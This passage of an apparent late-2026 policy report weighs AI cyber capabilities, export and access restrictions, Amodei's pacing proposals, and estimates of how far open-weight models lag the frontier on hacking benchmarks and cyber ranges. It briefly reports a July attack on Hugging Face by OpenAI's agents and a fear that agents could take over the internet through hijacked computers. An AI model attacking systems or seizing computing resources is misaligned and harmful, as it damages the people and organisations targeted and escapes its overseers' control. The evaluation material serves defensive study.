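The models did not have to search for the function, and AISLE often added a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges that this makes the results an upper bound on what the models could do alone. After publication, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on the repaired code. One was right every time, and three were wrong every time. A tool with that error rate would overwhelm a software maintainer with false alarms if it scanned a whole operating system.

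AISLE also asked the smaller models how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The full attack needs more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow carries only about 304. Mythos had solved this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the smaller models proposed that, although several suggested other approaches, which AISLE did not test. Fort accepts that Mythos-class models are distinctly better at this sort of inventive engineering, but he thinks it matters less for defence, where most of the work is finding and patching flaws.

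Vidoc's test was closer to real work but did not use open-weight models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports runs with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, closed models that anyone could pay to use, inside an open-source coding agent. Vidoc chose the file. The model then divided it into sections, and separate agents examined each one and could consult the rest of the code. At least one of the models found the publicised flaw in three of five cases, succeeding in every run:

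| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (encryption library) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

Scanning one file cost less than $30. At close to that price, searching a codebase of 10,000 files would cost nearly $300,000, so knowing which file to open is a large advantage. Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full FreeBSD attack.

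Both companies sell security systems built around AI models, and both conclude that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc's post ends with a pitch for its product. Their commercial interest is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, though both firms gave enough detail for others to see the limits of their tests.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that sceptics such as the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted AISLE's results. Fort himself, replying in the discussion of that piece, called the results "toy experiments" and pointed instead to his company's record on real software. That record is better evidence. Since mid-2025 AISLE has found more than 180 previously unknown vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Fort says it found six after Mythos had searched the code and found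 one. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* he counts three each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle. These tallies do not control for money or effort, and AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's. They show that a specialist company could find serious flaws without Mythos, but not that a criminal with a downloaded model could.

### Epoch's review of the evidence

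Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), published the day before the directive, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

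Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos also found only one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch thought the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

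So the opponents are largely right that the ability to find flaws had spread before June. They have much less evidence about exploits, which neither AISLE nor Vidoc tested from start to finish. Epoch concluded that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Its findings also give the opponents some support, because a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. This saves human reviewers time, so defenders lose something valuable when they lose that ability.

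### Where the argument assumes its conclusion

Release dates, capability measurements and sales figures can show whether rivals keep building and whether customers leave. The first is harder to judge because rivals may continue but move more slowly. Moussouris wrote in July that Chinese developers were advancing partly by distilling American models, and that the cut-off had inconvenienced them without slowing them down. If distillation matters that much, a longer restriction might well slow them, and nobody could have measured the effect of an 18-day cut-off so soon.

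How much defenders lose depends on the kind of restriction. In June every customer lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while under a gated programme only excluded users lose access. The claim about learning is plausible but harder to test, because nobody can count the inventions that excluded users would have made.

Opponents conclude that once a rival catches up, the country is no safer and has lost its lead, but both claims rest on assumptions they need to prove. The first is true only if nobody used the delay to fix anything. If hospitals and software makers have patched the flaws that matter, the same capability does less harm when it arrives. Opponents have a fair point about the June shutdown, since vetted defenders also lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although officials may have used the time to harden federal networks. The second claim is true only if the country's laboratories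 stopped improving while the finished model sat unreleased. A developer that kept training may have something better by the time a rival matches the old model.

Even if rivals will catch up anyway, opponents of restriction still need to show that an earlier release would help defenders more than attackers. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, releasing now gives six extra months with the capability to attackers and to all the defenders whom a gated programme would have excluded. Saxe argues that defenders would gain more from that time, but he relies on the history of less capable tools and assumes that AI agents will fix flaws as quickly as they find them.

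## The view that restriction is safe while the lead lasts

Some people argue that a country need not choose between holding back and staying ahead, because it can safely slow down while it leads. How much restraint is safe then depends on the length of its lead. Anthropic's chief executive put forward the best-known version of this argument in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asks companies to improve their models more slowly, so he is proposing pacing rather than restricted access. A company that slows its training lets rivals narrow the gap in the models themselves.

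Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has, he writes, advanced much faster since about the summer because companies increasingly use it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. He saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

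### Amodei's three steps and their limit

The first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, similar to the access bank supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that this step would need an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. The third step is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Such an agreement could range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

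The lead limits how far the second step can go. Amodei writes that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" while using some of it to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would keep the lead large by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and by curbing model theft and unauthorised distillation. Only the measures against distillation affect who may use a finished model.

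In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei added proposals for domestic rules. He wanted the government to be able to block both public releases and a company's internal use of a model, through a defined administrative process of the kind Anthropic had found missing in June. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. To preserve the lead, he backed three export-control bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

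Amodei's own figures are hard to reconcile. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the sequel in which he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his rule, democracies acting alone could usually slow down by a year at most, which would use up their lead. The "year or two" he hopes for would require a longer lead or China's agreement.

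Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years would be far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

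Lifland's group has also modelled smaller steps. A 60-to-90-day waiting period for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this causes a delay of only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, for systems nobody has built. They suggest that Anthropic's steps fit within the American lead because they cause very little delay.

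### What Anthropic stands to gain

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would profit from several of the measures he favours. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers whose cheaper models compete with Claude, and action against distillation protects its product. A shared limit on progress would also tend to keep American companies in their current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its American rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to go public. It listed on 19 November, 11 days before the sequel, and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

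Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. In October Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was referring to Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which it could lose without the United States falling behind China.

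The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, so nobody can check that the company postponed it. It also concedes that Anthropic's listing documents had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in those documents carries legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone decides when to end it.

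### A lead in months or in computing power

Slowing down and widening the US lead are compatible if the lead consists of something other than the latest model, though The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to do both. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) measures the lead in computing power and puts the United States ahead of China by about nine to one. He considers this a multiyear advantage, while the lead in research is only a few months.

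Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power, so this might let the American laboratory work 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. The United States could then give up some of its lead in models and still match China's pace with a fraction of its computing power. Or it could use, say, twice as much computing power for research as China does, let the lead grow, and use the rest for safety and security.

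A lead in chips should last longer than a lead in models, since a rival can distil a model much faster than it can build a chip industry. It also makes slowing research look less risky for a country worried about military or economic power. But it does little for a hospital, which has only until criminals get a model as capable as Mythos to patch its software, however many chips America has in reserve. Parrack also warns that the lead in models is illusory if China can steal weights or copy research secrets, and he would use some of the time gained by pacing to secure the laboratories.

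### Rules at home, bans abroad

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying models to foreigners fails, but that rules at home need not make a country less competitive. By that reasoning, the June directive was mistaken in trying to exclude foreign nationals, while a safety test for every model on the American market could be worthwhile.

The two halves of this position need separate evidence. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, gives the first half some support, since foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to it the next day. But a developer trying to distil the best American model might not do as well with a weaker one, so restricting access may still slow rivals even where users can find a substitute. The second half depends on what the rules require. A developer is unlikely to lose its position because of a two-week test, but it might during an open-ended wait for permission.

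In June 2023, when Congress was beginning to consider rules for systems like ChatGPT, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that regulation would not set America back, and that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate. Chinese language models lagged behind American ones at the time. Their developers depended on American research and imported chips, and had to satisfy their government's censors.

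The gap they described has since narrowed. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as showing a narrow American lead at the frontier, and adds that Chinese firms are arguably ahead in industrial deployment and in adoption across the Global South. A rule that delays American developers by six months is therefore riskier than it was in 2023. Having no rule is also riskier, now that models have broken into real companies during tests. China still depends on foreign chips, and the 2023 argument now relies mainly on that.

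### Qian's objection

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objected that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. Several people in Washington had told her that tighter export controls and action against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead it needed to be, none of them had a clear answer. She concluded from the range of US policies against China that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If so, trying to get ahead first can postpone restraint indefinitely, because a country can always try to extend its lead.

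President Trump's position supports her argument. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he opposes slowing down because, he says, the United States leads China and "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei, by Mowshowitz's account, thinks the same lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The objection applies less to his conduct, since Anthropic has already delayed a training run, but he does not say how small a lead would be too small. Anthropic's paper on competition with China in 2028 comes closest to setting a target. In its hopeful scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and still pulling away, but the scenario does not specify when the country should start using its lead to slow down.

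Qian thinks the goal keeps moving because people credit China with advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and many people infer that it will be able to run more AI. She replies that China has less electricity per person than the United States, that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and that power is useless for AI without advanced chips.

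The national average per person proves little, because a data centre needs spare power in one place. Her point about chips is much stronger. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also finds that Chinese laboratories lack chips and capital. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis putting the total computing power from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic lobbies for chip controls, so its choice of figures deserves some caution. Chinese laboratories also get computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centres. If those sources grew or the controls ended, China's spare electricity would start to matter. Qian is right about a slowdown of months, provided that the chip controls hold.

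Some people point to well-known researchers returning to China. Qian responds that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and their shortage of computing power gives researchers less freedom to experiment. This is good evidence against a mass return, but it doesn't cover people who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that developed its own talent. Qian adds that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but DeepSeek stays within months of the frontier with that small team, so its size offers little reassurance. Her narrower claim, that migration would change little during a short slowdown, is easier to accept.

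She treats data in a similar way. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries start with much the same, mostly Western, web data. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, the later stage that relies on specialised data and practice tasks, and she finds that China's suppliers of these are far behind. But a developer can also get post-training material by distilling a stronger model, so China's weakness in data may last only as long as American companies can stop Chinese developers from distilling their models.

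### What a usable rule would need

To meet Qian's objection, a rule would need a measured lead, a stated minimum for that lead, a time limit and a condition for lifting the restriction. No proposal public by early December 2026 appears to include all four, though most of them exist somewhere.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Nearest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Measured lead | Each side picks the evidence that suits it | Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months; Parrack's nine to one in computing power |
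| Stated minimum | "Get ahead first" never ends | Parrack's example of research spending at twice China's |
| Time limit | A temporary measure becomes permanent by default | Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
| Condition for lifting | Nobody knows what work would end the restriction | The safety thresholds in Amodei's sequel |

Amodei supplies three of the four in some form, but he attaches them to different measures. The time limit applies to the waiting period, which a government agency could extend substantially. The thresholds, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes as mandatory, determine whether a company may move on to a more advanced model. Neither depends on how far behind China is. Parrack's figure of twice China's spending is an illustration, and it would limit research rather than access to a finished model.

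AI progress is also hard to measure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Outsiders can calculate it for a model they can download, but usually not for one a rival keeps private. Amodei uses the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a template for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

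A rule about access could avoid some of this difficulty, because it depends only on the lead in the ability that makes the model dangerous. To take invented figures, a government might restrict access to a model with Mythos's cyber abilities as long as tests showed the best available rival at least four months behind. The restriction would expire after 90 days unless officials published a reason to renew it. It would end sooner if the makers of the most widely used software had patched the serious flaws the model found, or if a rival came within four months, since the remaining head start might then be too short to justify excluding everyone else.

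## How far behind rivals and open-weight models are

Most independent estimates from the second half of 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, which prompted that year's restrictions. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are also rough estimates of how far China trails the United States. However, estimates for a single model can differ by five months or more, depending on who tests it and how.

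### How a score becomes a number of months

To measure a lag, an evaluator tests the follower's newest model and then looks for the date when the leader first had a model that scored at least as well. If the follower releases a model with score *s* on date *t*, and *T*(*s*) is the date of the leader's first model to score *s* or more, the lag is:

*L* = *t* − *T*(*s*)

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had come close to that level in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on this index.

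GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring closed model on sale that day, had 157.7 points, about six more than Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to nearly eight points. Kimi K2.6 was still five months behind by the formula, which counts from the date a closed model first reached its score.

These scores are uncertain, and Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the model would be closest to GPT-5, a lag of more than eight months, and at the high end it would have beaten every closed model then on sale. An average over several models is more reliable. In May 2026, Epoch put the average general lag since January at four months and eight points, up from three months and about seven points in October 2025.

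Estimates of how far one model lags another can depend as much on the choice of dates as on the scores. OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than o3, came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

Developers also have unannounced models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Anthropic had held Mythos for about two months before announcing it. Release dates therefore understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are. The laboratories behind them have unreleased models too, and outsiders rarely know when either group finished one.

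The dates to use when measuring the gap depend on the purpose. Defenders would compare when they first get to use a model with when criminals can download an equivalent. An open-weight model may at first be available only through its developer's interface. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. A government worried about a rival's research would compare the dates when each side finished its model.

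### What the British and American institutes measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the lag in cyber abilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It puts two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

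The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research and cryptography. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require more than 10 years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

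The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this range was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline figure.

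AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall because it cannot plan over a long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. But an attacker who wants a model to work unsupervised needs it to have both abilities, so the longer lag is relevant to the danger of unsupervised attacks.

The four-month figure is based on GLM-5.2 matching February's closed models by June. In April, however, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that matching the February models did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat those jumps.

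*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports early tests that AISI ran in July with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

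Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one run out of 10, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven runs out of 10. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They called the assessment preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run.

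These results allow very different estimates of the lag. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, so if a single completion is enough, Kimi K3 was about three months behind. If the standard is completing the attack in most runs, or taking full control of a target on ExploitBench, the lag could not yet be measured, because Kimi K3 had not met it. Criminals can retry a failed attack, so one success in 10 is a concern. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route through it. Against a real company, a failed attempt might alert the security team and end the attack.

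American rivals were much closer to each other. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of 10 runs, as did an early version of Mythos. A later version of Mythos completed it in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If a government restricts only one company, customers and attackers may therefore be able to get a similar model from a domestic competitor within weeks.

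### GLM-5.3 and its developer's own scores

On 14 August Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and claimed that the model came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's figures, which nobody had independently verified at the time.

| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
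|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The CyberGym score alone does not establish that an open-weight developer caught up with Mythos 5 in two months. The benchmark tests a fairly narrow skill. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a model has to produce an input that triggers a known bug, not discover a new one. All 1,507 cases were public by April 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, which puts the top three models within one percentage point of each other, so the test may no longer be hard enough to separate them.

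CyberGym scores also depend on how much information the model gets about the bug. When the benchmark's creators tested GPT-4.1, an older model, it succeeded in 3.5% of cases with the least information and 17.1% with the most. Scores are comparable only if the models had the same level of information.

ExploitBench shows a much larger difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4% and Kimi K3 at 32.2% on that test. These scores agree with the two government institutes' findings, which makes Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 more credible. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* puts Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on CAISI's run of the test. If those figures are comparable with Z.ai's, GLM-5.3 reached a level in August that closed models had first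 reached in April, a lag of about four months.

The measured gap between models depends partly on the budget they are given. In the timed test, GLM-5.3 finished 25 more tasks with four extra hours and Mythos 5 finished 66 more, so an evaluator who stopped both after two hours would have found a smaller difference. The budget also mattered in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, where, according to Yellow, scores were still rising when models reached the 100-million-token limit.

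Epoch has since measured GLM-5.3 on its combined cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in a summary dated 16 October, ranks it first among open-weight models and level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the August launch gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate deserves more weight than one based on a single benchmark, and Epoch does not sell the model. The estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was catching up with the models that preceded Mythos, even though its best individual score beat Mythos 5's.

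### The network tests of November

Two private companies published tests in November that put open-weight models closer to the leaders. Vals, an AI evaluation company, built two simulated company networks. In the first, a model had to get in through a public website, and in the second, it had to break into one company to reach another. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives, while an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%.

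In the harder of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68%). If the overall averages weight both scenarios equally, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the easier one, by roughly 78% to 75%. The open-weight model fell further behind in the longer operation, as in AISI's tests.

Vals researcher Nikhil Ravi concluded that downloadable models were starting to catch up with the best models in trusted-access programmes, according to The Geek. That seems fair for the model he tested, but Vals did not compare DeepSeek's model with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September. Converting the gap of eight percentage points into months would also require running older closed models on the same networks to find out when one first reached 73%.

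In a narrower test, the security company A Security planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several web applications and had every model investigate the same 100 leads within a system of four cooperating agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. None of the five closed models beat them, and GPT-5.6 Sol was among those that did worse. A Security had built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training, but the models started with leads and a system that organised their work. The result supports AISLE's and Vidoc's claim that a good system can make cheaper models competitive at finding flaws, but it doesn't show how well those models would do without one.

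### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag can differ widely even for a single model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026. Each lag in this table is based on the release dates of the closed models that the tester considered equal to V4-Pro.

| Tester and test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in its own technical report | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 to 3 months |
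| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, five subjects including cybersecurity | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek's model did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. Developers can train on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, which raises scores more than it improves general ability, but this is harder when the questions are secret. They can also choose which results to publish. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and a US government body may well like to report an American lead. But AISI, which works for a different government, also found a longer lag than DeepSeek claimed.

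Some testing errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. To get the best performance from a model, evaluators have to adjust its instructions, tools and settings, which they call elicitation. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Evaluators also often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose service can be unreliable. A Security had problems with one host for DeepSeek's model and had to switch to another. A determined attacker could spend weeks adapting one model to one kind of target, and might get more out of it than a government laboratory does in a general test.

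In both AISI's and Vals's tests, open-weight models came closest on short tasks and fell behind on long ones. Short tasks are a reasonable guide to what a skilled criminal could do with a model's help, since the criminal would supply the plan. Long tasks are a better guide to what an unskilled criminal could do by handing the model the whole job.

Evaluators also disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had shrunk in cyber tasks since 2025. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four over roughly the same period, and CAISI's results showed China falling further behind. Artificial Analysis's independent index, which The Decoder cites against CAISI, showed a fairly constant gap. These findings do not establish a trend in either direction, because they cover different abilities and the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

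### A steady lag behind a moving frontier

If progress speeds up, a follower can fall much further behind the leader in capability even if its lag in months stays the same. Suppose the length of task the leader's models can complete doubles every *d* months. A follower *L* months behind can then complete tasks 2^(−*L*/*d*) times as long as the leader's. With a six-month lag, the follower can complete tasks half as long if the doubling time is six months, but only a quarter as long if it falls to three months. These figures are invented, but AISI's tests showed a real speed-up of this kind in 2026.

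No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy simulates a research company's network, with stronger security and no planted route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

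On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI announced Sol in late June and released GPT-6 Astra in September, so in little more than two months its best public model went from never solving the simulation to solving it in every run it finished.

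The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also much faster and cheaper, typically needing about 15 hours and $168 worth of tokens, compared with nearly 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed in widely used software, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and that a configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder, some Windows defences were off, and the software lacked patches issued since September. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* adds that, unlike most real organisations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. The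 result therefore shows what the models could do once inside a network with no security team, but not whether they could break into a well-run company from outside or avoid detection by a capable security team.

But many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. AISI also regards its results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

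The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 would probably have failed the Zero Energy range every time, while the leading model solved it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and by Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 was weaker than Sol on ExploitBench, scoring 54.4% against 76.5%. A defender who heard only that open-weight models were about six months behind might underestimate this gap.

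The same speed of progress gives defenders less time to prepare. Haigh estimates that open-weight models lag by four to six months, so he expects them to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Counting from Astra's release in September, that lag would put the match between January and March. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months would put it in March or April. Both dates depend on open-weight developers being able to match the latest jump as quickly as they matched earlier models.

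## Whether rivals slow down when the leader holds back

Haigh's forecast for 2027 assumes that open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, will stay about as far behind the leaders as they usually are. They might fall further behind if American companies stopped releasing new models for them to learn from. Opponents of restriction generally expect rivals to keep advancing even if the leader holds back. Some analysts think rivals are delayed whenever the leader holds back, so the leader would give up much less of its lead by doing so. This hasn't been tested directly, because the leading American developers have never all withheld their models at once. Some indirect evidence emerged in late 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy and the US government tightened its chip controls.

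### How a follower stays close

A leader's releases, methods and suppliers can make it cheaper for another developer to stay close behind. ChinaTalk calls this kind of fast following "drafting", after the racing cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Distillation gets most of the attention, but it is only one way to follow.

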